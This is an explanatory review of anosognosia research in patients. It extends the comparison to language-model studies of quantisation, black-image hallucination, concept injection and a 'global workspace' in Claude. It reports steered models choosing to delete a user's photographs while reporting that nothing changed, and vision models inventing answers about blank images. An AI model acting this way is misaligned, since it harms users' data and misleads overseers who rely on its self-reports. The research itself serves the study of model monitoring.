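*Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) is the source of the lifting task. The researchers asked 12 patients to pick up objects such as a saucepan, a tray of glasses and a long stick, and to hold them level. Someone using both hands would put the right hand at the right-hand end, but someone using one hand has to grip near the middle. The patients said they would use both hands. Five nevertheless gripped, on average, more than a quarter of the way in from the right-hand end, which was the researchers' cutoff. One of the five only just passed it, at 25.2%. Two patients always gripped the end. The remaining five moved inward mainly for the longest objects, perhaps because the length drew their attention to the left.

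With only 12 patients, the true share who would pass this test could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Passing it may also not show that a patient has a hidden belief that they are paralysed. The patients had their strokes an average of 75 days earlier, so they may have learned the grip as a habit from weeks of handling things with one hand.

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, ran the sentence task with seven patients who denied their paralysis and seven who admitted it. The patients had to avoid completing each sentence with the response that came automatically. Compared with the aware group, the patients with anosognosia were slowed more by sentences about disability than by other unpleasant sentences, even though they said the disability sentences did not apply to them.

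The aware patients knew about their paralysis too, so knowledge alone cannot explain why the patients who denied theirs slowed down more. Fotopoulou and colleagues suggest that information about the paralysis interferes with the response without entering patients' conscious beliefs about themselves. A less interesting possibility is that doctors keep questioning these patients about the arm, which makes disability an uncomfortable subject whether or not they have registered the paralysis.

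In the reaching task from *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, the examiner asked patients to grab the examiner's hand with their paralysed hand. Seven patients used their good hand to lift the paralysed one toward the examiner, or to pull the examiner's hand over to it. *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness* (Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, 2013) compared two patients with anosognosia with two who knew they were paralysed. To open a bottle, the aware patients held it between their legs, while the patients with anosognosia turned the cap as if their paralysed left hand were holding the bottle.

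Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 people with right-hemisphere damage a questionnaire about their abilities and tasks that are easier with two hands. They found that the awareness patients expressed in words could differ from the awareness they showed in action. Moro and colleagues object that two separate tests may differ in difficulty, so they asked patients about objects and then had them lift those same objects.

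### Admitting the paralysis but acting as if it were absent

Some patients show something like the reverse. One of Moro and colleagues' patients, PS, gave only one wrong answer in a 23-point interview about his condition. But when asked to lift objects, he always said he could use both hands, and he gripped most of the objects at their very ends, which was consistent with what he said. He had admitted his condition in general but failed to apply that admission to the object in front of him.

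Another patient, TD, answered every question about the paralysed arm and leg correctly, yet claimed to be able to do all four everyday activities on the list, including getting dressed and walking. Even so, TD gripped the objects the way a person must when using only one hand.

Some patients admit the paralysis but still claim to move. Of the 15 patients in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* who came to admit it within a week, four still said they had moved the arm when asked to try. Such cases make a clean double dissociation between words and actions hard to find, because patients can contradict themselves in words alone and their answers change from day to day.

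### Comparing intended and sensed movement

When people decide to move, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict what the movement will feel like. On the *comparator account*, a mechanism then compares this prediction with the signals that return from the limb:

mismatch = predicted movement − sensed movement

If the limb is paralysed, the brain predicts a large movement but senses none, so the person should discover that something is wrong. Two main proposals try to explain why this fails. In the first, the brain no longer plans movements of the limb, so it predicts nothing and the absence of movement causes no mismatch. In the second, the brain still plans the movement, but damage to the comparator keeps it from detecting the mismatch, so the person experiences the predicted movement.

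Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, tested whether patients still plan the movement. When blindfolded healthy people draw lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left, the lines become oval. The same happened to three patients with anosognosia, although their left hands did not move. It did not happen to five patients who knew they were paralysed, or to two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but seldom do.

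This is good evidence that the three patients planned the circles, which counts against the first proposal in their cases. The experiment measured only the plan's effect on the healthy hand, so it does not show that the comparator was damaged.

Evidence for a damaged comparator comes mainly from a 2005 study by Berti and colleagues. Blakeslee reports in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind* that the team scanned 30 people with paralysis on the left. Twelve had neglect, 17 had both neglect and anosognosia, and one had anosognosia alone. Comparing these groups, the team linked anosognosia to damage in premotor areas, which help prepare movements. Klein and colleagues note that the prefrontal cortex was also involved, but less often, as was the insula, a region deep inside each hemisphere that processes signals from the body.

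Berti and colleagues proposed that the premotor areas monitor movements as well as preparing them. Damage in these areas fits that idea, but it does not show what the areas did before they were damaged. Only one patient had anosognosia without neglect, so it was hard to separate the two conditions. Other studies point to the insula instead.

Loss of feeling in the limb could also hide the mismatch, because the limb would send back no reliable signal. But five of Moro and colleagues' 12 patients had no sensory loss, so anosognosia does not require it.

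Patients' reports of their own attempts to move are a bigger problem for the comparator account. When the examiner asked the 29 recent stroke patients to reach with the paralysed arm, nine said they had done it, but 13 said they had not. Those 13 had noticed the failure and still did not conclude that they were paralysed. The claims of movement were also unstable, as six of the ten patients who made one and repeated the task on a later day changed their answer. If a vivid false sensation of movement caused the anosognosia, more patients should have reported it, and more consistently.

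### Disconnected networks and beliefs that do not change

A person who fails to notice a single failed movement can still learn about the paralysis by looking at the arm or listening to a doctor. The lack of a momentary error signal, like the one that follows a wrong key press, therefore can't fully explain anosognosia that lasts for weeks. The patient must also somehow keep believing that the arm works as it did before the stroke.

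Pacella and colleagues looked for damage that could explain this. They compared the brain scans of 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 who admitted their paralysis, all with right-hemisphere strokes. Using each patient's lesion, they estimated which long-distance connections the stroke had probably cut. Anosognosia went with damage to three systems:

- the premotor loop, which helps monitor movements;
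- part of the limbic system, which supports emotion, memory and thoughts about oneself;
- the ventral attention network, which helps people notice important events.

Damage to all three, combined with damage to specific areas such as the insula, predicted anosognosia better than damage to any one of them. Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients both fail to monitor their movements and have trouble updating beliefs about themselves. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method and also linked the condition to several networks.

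The result fits two explanations. A patient may need damage to all three systems to develop anosognosia, or some patients may have trouble mainly with monitoring movements and others mainly with changing beliefs, so that a model including all the systems predicts best across the group. The scans also show only where a lesion is, so they can't establish whether a patient can update a belief. Pacella and colleagues assessed their patients with anosognosia an average of 36 days after the stroke, so the results may apply less well to the many people who recover within a week.

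### Watching oneself on video

If the comparator fails only while a person is trying to move, showing them the failure later might help. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues described a patient who recovered awareness after watching a video replay of herself. In 2015 Besharati and colleagues showed two more patients videos of themselves, and their awareness also improved.

A video shows patients their body as another person would see it, and they are not trying to move the arm while they watch. Gainotti suggests that this lets them bypass the damaged system that monitors their own movements. This also suggests that these patients could still change the belief when they were given evidence in the right form, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were generally unable to update beliefs.

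Three patients are too few to show how often the method works, and many people recover without treatment. A sudden change right after the video is more convincing than gradual improvement would be, but only a comparison group could show how much the video adds. Gainotti also describes a patient who became more aware with video feedback but found the discovery so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions. His unawareness, at least, had protected him from that distress, whether or not a need for protection had caused it.

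### Why a loss of sight can go unnoticed

Unawareness is also common after partial loss of vision. Across studies of people with hemianopia, 19% to 88% did not know they had lost half their visual field. Most accept the loss once a test shows it to them, so they had failed to notice it but are not resisting the evidence. Among 153 people with macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision, 56% were unaware of blind spots in both eyes, some as large as a hand held at arm's length.

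Michel and colleagues argue that people have to infer a loss of vision, rather than notice it directly, by comparing what they see with what they would expect to see with normal sight. If this comparison produces no error signal, people go on assuming that their sight is fine.

The process can fail in several ways. In some cases of Anton syndrome, the patient may mistake mental images for sight, as the man with the comb perhaps did. In others, the damage that destroyed sight may also have destroyed the ability to imagine what normal sight was like. One man who had lost all colour vision was astonished when doctors showed him the loss, and blamed poor lighting. Asked whether colourless food had bothered him, he answered that spinach "is just green". He still knew the colours of things as facts, but this knowledge had not made him realise that he no longer saw them. In slow eye diseases, a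 patient's expectations may change along with their vision, so the two never differ by much. Damage to the frontal lobes may also prevent a person from drawing the right conclusion even when an error signal arrives.

This account predicts, surprisingly, that people will notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one, because they need some working vision to form the expectation. Several patients became aware of their blindness or colour blindness only as their sight began to return. But their brains may have been recovering in several ways at once, so these cases support the prediction only weakly.

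### Which links are broken

Doctors usually diagnose anosognosia when a patient wrongly answers a question about their own body. Many different failures can produce the same wrong answer, which is probably why the term covers so many of them.

In the five patients who gripped objects toward the middle, the paralysis influenced their grip but not their answers. They used information about the paralysis without reporting it, as patients with blindsight do with visual information on the traditional reading. A patient who never plans the movement, or cannot imagine normal sight, may have no error signal in the first place, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to look for. The 13 patients who said that the arm had not moved did register and report the failure, but did not draw the obvious conclusion that the arm was paralyzed. PS had drawn that conclusion but failed to use it when he planned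 how to lift a tray.

Moro and colleagues gave their 12 patients a second task, which shows that people with the same diagnosis can differ in how far they recognise their paralysis. They asked the patients to try five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot or dealing cards, and to judge their ability before, during and after each attempt. Three patients often recognised the problem before or during the attempt, including the two who had always gripped objects at the very end, as if both hands worked. Across the group, patients whose grip allowed more for the paralysis tended to change their judgements less when they tried to act (a correlation of −0.68).

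## Models asked about changes to their own processing

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, borrow the name of this condition for language models that do not notice a change to their own weights. The change is *quantisation*, a common way to shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s, which a group of neighbouring weights shares:

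w′ = s × round(w / s)

With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 different values within its group, so the rounding is coarse.

Izawa and colleagues compressed four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using several methods. They asked each copy whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantised, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions. The 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit copies answered differently, but the results varied widely between compression methods, and Izawa and colleagues attributed the differences to a general loss of ability.

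A linear probe, however, could distinguish the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model. The researchers ran the same 3,000 prompts through each copy and trained the probe to identify the copy from its activations at the last token. Before the first compressed layer, the probe was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% just after that layer and stayed above 80% through the rest of the network.

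The probe's task is easier than it sounds. If a layer multiplies its input x by the weights W, the compressed layer computes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

where E is the rounding error. Once someone has compressed the model, E never changes, so it can distort the activations in a similar way on every prompt. The probe only has to learn what that distortion looks like in three particular copies, which it can do without detecting low precision in general.

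### Teaching a model to name its precision

Izawa and colleagues then trained the models to answer the question about bits. They attached the same adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to all three copies of a model. The copies received identical text, so only their internal differences could indicate the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and ended at 100%, even on wordings not used in training. When all three copies were the same 16-bit model, accuracy stayed at chance.

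The skill did not carry over to other kinds of compression. Copies reduced to 8 bits by two other methods always output that they were 16-bit. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the method stayed the same and only the number of weights sharing a step size changed. A different method produces a different E, and the adapter had apparently learned labels for the distortions in its training data. After training, the models also output more often that they were modified or quantised, but so did the 16-bit copies, which were neither.

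Some patients with anosognosia recovered awareness after watching a video of themselves, so Izawa and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers to a benchmark question before asking about its state. This brought no consistent improvement. But the video clearly shows an arm that does not move, whereas the answers held almost no trace of the compression. When the uncompressed model read them, a probe on its activations identified their source just under 40% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A model trained to compare answers from all three copies could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but training barely helped when the model saw only a single answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could learn from clearer signs of the compression.

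### Does the name fit?

Many of these copies had little impairment to be unaware of. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 8-bit compression changed the average scores of three of the four models by 0.2 points or less. A few copies got much worse, including a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B that lost 43 of its 69 points. But the questions were about modifications and bits, whereas doctors ask patients what they can do. A better test of anosognosia would ask that copy to predict its MMLU-Pro score.

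The patients have also lost an ability that healthy people have, since a healthy person whose arm stops moving notices at once. Even the 16-bit models could not reliably report their own precision. Izawa and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that language models probably never developed the monitoring that brain damage disrupts. The models' failure may be closer to a healthy person's inability to feel how thick the insulation around their nerve fibres is, which it would be odd to call anosognosia.

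The models may fail because they lack a standard for comparison, a reason Michel and colleagues gave for unnoticed blindness. A compressed model may have no record of its earlier activations. Izawa and colleagues propose training a model to remember the pattern of its uncompressed state and to report departures from it, but they have not yet tried this.

### Black images and Anton syndrome

Patients with Anton syndrome describe things they cannot see, and some vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do much the same. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine of these models 1,000 questions about photographs, then replaced every photograph with a plain black image. A linear probe at the best layer of each model distinguished the black images from the photographs with at least 0.99 accuracy. Yet when given the black images, the models answered between 1.1%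 and 99.4% of the questions as if they could see something, depending on the model.

The probe result is unsurprising, since a black image differs from a photograph in almost every pixel. Hong and Quan show that the black image affects the output, though they do not claim that the models use the difference. In about three-quarters of the 9,000 combinations of model and question, the black image made at least one sentence such as "The image is completely black" at least 4.5 times as likely per token and substantially changed the model's predictions for its answer. In 47.8% of all combinations, the model then refused to answer or said that the image was blank. In 28.1%, it made up an answer anyway.

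These figures correct earlier versions of the paper, which counted many refusals as invented answers. The old test compared the probability of the model's reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence. The model's own wording is nearly always more probable, even when the reply is itself a refusal.

The resemblance to Anton syndrome is limited. The patients have lost their sight, while the models' vision works normally but was given a black image. The patients also insist that they can see when a doctor asks them directly, whereas the models were asked questions worded as if the image showed a scene. Some of the models' answers may also be correct, because 350 of the questions asked whether an object was present, and a plain "no" would be true of a black image. The rates therefore depend on how Hong and Quan scored such replies.

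Two models from the newer Qwen3-VL family refused to answer 93% to 98% of questions, while Pixtral-12B answered 72%. Within two older families, the larger model made up answers more often than the smaller one. The probe worked in all nine models, so these differences cannot be explained by how well each model distinguishes a black image. Hong and Quan attribute the newer family's refusals to its later training. If training can fix the problem this thoroughly, the older models' answers seem to reflect a habit of answering every question more than a failure to monitor their own vision.

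### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model given a black image could notice the problem from its input alone. Jack Lindsey removed that possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the activations directly. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when someone asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, and steered them with a vector while asking whether they detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have worked out the answer from its own words.

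Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without one. The highest false-alarm rate reasonably consistent with zero in 100 is about 3%, which gives

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) ≥ −0.84 + 1.88 ≈ 1.0

The 20% is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best layer and strength. Still, a low hit rate with no false alarms would be expected from a fairly sensitive subject with a strict criterion, much as Phillips describes GY. Direct evidence of a criterion comes from a smaller model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Macar and colleagues added one learned vector to Gemma-3-27B and found that it raised the model's reports of injected concepts by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation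 unchanged.

The injections did not increase Claude's yes answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it more inclined to say yes. But the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it appeared to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

Another of his experiments recalls the comparator account of anosognosia, in which the brain compares an intended movement with the one it senses. Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that it was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, the model more often replied that it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after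 the forced word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with its earlier activations, and supplying a false intention removes the mismatch.

Singh and colleagues question whether detecting an injected concept counts as introspection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose only between an injected thought and no change, it reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When it was also given a third option, reporting a manipulated prompt, its answers were close to chance. Gemma-3-27B could not distinguish the two manipulations either.

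These models may therefore detect an oddity without identifying whether it is in the text or in their activations, which limits what their reports mean. But on the injection trials the text was the same as usual, so any extra reports must have come from the changed activations. Singh and colleagues accept that the input does not contain information about this change. Their stricter definition also requires a separate process that represents the model's own computation, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot show that such a process exists.

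### Eight models that report no change

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no sign of this ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they processed ordinary benchmark questions and asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. Each altered trial had a matching unaltered trial. Across 508 pairs, d′ was 0.00, with a 95% range of about −0.04 to 0.04. A larger test of two of the models, with 11,216 pairs, gave a d′ of 0.004.

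The alterations were easy to decode. At the layer where Ferrara made the change, probes detected it with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in a Mistral model of about the same size. Probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test cases. He also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report this kind of alteration, and it answered all 200 test trials correctly, even though none of the test directions had appeared in training. That is much better generalisation than Izawa and colleagues found, but training and testing used the same type of change at the same layer.

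Qwen2.5-7B's d′ of zero comes from the scoring convention. The model said "no change" on essentially every trial, so its answers, like Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES, cannot be used to measure its sensitivity. Again, a graded measure gave information that the answers did not. Qwen2.5-7B stated less confidence in its answer when Ferrara had altered its activations, and this confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUC of 0.647. His results show that yes-or-no questions could not be used to monitor these models, but they do not show that the models were insensitive to the change.

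This does not directly contradict Lindsey's results. The Claude models were more capable, the prompt explained what an injected thought was, and the injected vectors represented familiar words. When Lindsey used random vectors instead, Opus 4.1 detected them on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength.

### An inserted state that changes behaviour

A state that doesn't affect a model's behavior may not be worth reporting, so Ferrara next used one that does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, he used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about fear, sadness and other states. He added it to Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models while they did an ordinary task, then asked them what had changed. They could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

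The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with the pain direction. The result was similar when Ferrara kept the direction active during the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgments about a neutral passage that Ferrara presented as someone else's. Strong steering made Llama write about pain regardless of the question.

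The effect on behaviour was large. Ferrara gave the Qwen models a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. The table shows how often they chose to delete the photographs.

| Direction added | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Pain | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Sadness | 19.8% | 29.2% |
| Fear | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Random | 28.2% | 22.5% |

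In a related version of the task, he asked about the model's state after every choice. Under the pain direction, the larger Qwen model never reported any change in 1,212 trials, including 373 in which it had just chosen a harmful button.

The pain direction changes which button the model chooses, but when asked a follow-up question, the model answers that nothing has changed. This result is closer to blindsight than a high probe score is, because the experiment tests action and report separately, as Weiskrantz's commentary keys did.

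The effect on choices is less clear than the table suggests, because steering in a random direction also produced many harmful choices and the order of the options mattered. In the related task, the larger model deleted the user's files 67.3% of the time when the harmful button was described first, but 9.4% when it was described second. Much of the steering's effect in that task was therefore a shift toward the first option. The model's choices also differ from a blindsight patient's correct guesses because deleting photographs isn't a fitting response to anything.

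"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the direction. When Ferrara added it to Llama and had the model complete sentences about how it felt, it used words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but none for physical pain. If the direction produces something like self-reproach, a model would be right not to report pain. But it should still report that something had changed, and the larger Qwen model did not.

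A strict criterion for reporting a change cannot easily explain why the models failed to report one either. Ferrara made Llama and the smaller Qwen model choose between two labels, such as pain and fear, with no option to say that nothing had happened. GY did well when he had to choose, but the pain direction did not move these models' choices toward pain. Probes distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at the point where the answer formed, so the information was present there. Adapters could also learn to report it perfectly, but as with the compressed models, the skill was narrow. One trained Qwen model always called sadness "pain" because its training examples did not include sadness, and pain was the closest direction they did include.

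### Accurate reports without access

Models can also describe their internal states correctly by using only the text in their prompt. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about everyday actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked them to label new sentences. The models did well, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their activations. But when Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, it predicted one set of these labels about as well as the models did.

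Another set of labels came from a probe for whether the action was wrong, so a model could get these labels right by judging the action. Singh and colleagues also trained the probe on shuffled moral labels, which gave a direction unrelated to right and wrong. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. This fits the critique, but an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn from a few examples, even for a model with some access to its activations.

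In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) test separately whether a self-report is accurate and whether it depends on the process it describes. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences over five features, such as a washing machine's price and noise. The researchers never stated these preferences during training. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave each feature.

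The model learned to choose as intended long before it could describe its choices. At one point, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The preferences were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

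To test whether the reports depended on the same process as the choices, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of adapters. Each pair was for one new character, with one adapter built on the model's early stage and the other on its late stage. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports share more processing with the choices than inaccurate reports do. But every accurate model used the late stage and every inaccurate one used the early stage, so the gap may partly reflect some other difference between the stages.

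A separate experiment provides better evidence about what makes a report possible. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned to make the choices but could not describe them accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. They suggest that a model can describe a learned preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

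## A global workspace in language models

Researchers at Anthropic argue that Claude can report and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while most of its processing happens outside that set. If so, whether a representation is inside or outside the set should affect whether changing it changes what the model does.

The proposal borrows from *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright, and they have little access to one another's results. A workspace with limited capacity selects some of this information and broadcasts it to all the processes. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it for an unfamiliar task. Information that stays out of the workspace can still affect behaviour, but only through the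 process that handles it.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on nerve cells. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe this workspace as a network of cells with long connections, densest in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex. About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through the network in a process they call *ignition*. A weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon dies away.

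Blindsight looks like direct evidence for this divide, because visual information guides patients' guesses but not their reports. The theory would also explain why GY kept choosing the place where a pattern had appeared when asked to choose the place where it had not, since overriding a habitual response should require the workspace. But if GY had weak conscious vision and a strict criterion, as Phillips argues, his case does not show such a divide. Blindsight is also cited in support of a rival view, that a state is conscious only if the brain also represents being in it.

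### Finding the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) began with verbal report, looking for activity in Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, that makes the model more likely to write a particular word immediately or later.

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the *Jacobian*, approximates this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

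J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

On a single prompt, the derivatives reflect how the model happens to be using a concept there. The average shows the effect that an activation usually has. To turn an activation into a list of words, the researchers calculate

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where W_U holds the output weights for every token and norm is the model's usual rescaling. They call this the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which the triage study used.

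Each token a also has its own direction, v_a = J_ℓᵀ u_a, where u_a is the token's row of output weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, a small push along this direction raises the token's average score more than an equal push in any other direction. Unlike a probe, the J-lens needs no labels and picks directions by their effect on the output.

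The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of these vectors could reproduce nearly any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of mixtures that use only a few of them:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

About 25 vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Variance measures how large the activity is, which may differ from how much it matters. The lens also misses concepts that have no single token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black". Some of the rest of the variance may therefore belong to the same workspace, if there is one.

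The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers and mainly show the next token in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between these regions, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning

Most of the experiments exchange one concept for another. If the columns of V are the directions for the two concepts, the swap is

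c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ reads off how much of each direction the activation contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". When they replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They also injected single J-lens vectors, such as the one for "lightning", and asked Claude about injected thoughts. Claude named the injected concept in most trials.

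Researchers tested whether Claude can hold a concept in mind by telling it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-lens during the copying. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than these examples suggest, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant did reduce its presence.

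Another test compared telling Claude to imagine a kind of material with showing it real examples. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. Across four kinds of material, real examples moved such probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions moved them by about one at most.

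Multi-step reasoning is the most important case for control, because the intermediate concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal first. Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

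Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that Claude used the concept before it had computed the answer. It is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8" and the swap changed the answer without changing any reasoning.

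Claude can also use one concept to answer several questions. The same swap of France for China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. They worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

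### The same concept inside and outside the J-space

These swaps show that J-space directions can change answers, but other directions for the same concept might work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens, by subtracting average activations, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the reporting test and about 10% to 15% in the reasoning test. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

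| Test | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first test, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among Claude's five most likely outputs, and in the second, if the new answer ranked first. For the last column, the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values so that later layers could not turn the change into J-space activity.

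The J-space part's advantage in the naming test is partly built in, because its directions were chosen for their effect on what the model writes. The reasoning test is more informative, because the spider direction was chosen for producing the word "spider", not the answer "8". Changing the part outside the J-space still altered more than a quarter of the answers in that test. Most of that effect disappeared when the J-space could not change, so a state outside the J-space may still offer some control if later layers carry it into the J-space.

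### Tasks that continue without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for tasks in which Claude uses a fact without drawing on its J-space representation. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the J-space representation of Spanish with that of French while it read the question. Claude answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

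"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether a task depended on it. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question, so the difference may arise partly because Claude could still draw on the unchanged Spanish text to continue the passage.

In another test, Claude had to break lines of text at a consistent width. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap that should have changed a count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. The swap had almost nothing to exchange, so its failure adds little evidence beyond the absence of the numbers. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the J-lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

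Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-breaking result with blindsight because the count affects what Claude writes without being in a form Claude can report at the time. But Claude can report the count as soon as someone asks, whereas asking GY what he saw did not give him normal awareness of it. Claude is more like a healthy person who walks downstairs without counting the steps but could count them if asked.

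They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, sparing words that Claude was about to write. Even with the most extensive removal, Claude did about as well as before on five tasks:

- multiple-choice exam questions;
- picking the odd one out;
- finding answers in a passage;
- classifying sentiment;
- judging whether sentences are acceptable English.

Its scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation and sonnets. Maths scores fell much less when Claude could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. In summarising the work, Anthropic said that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in trivia scores.

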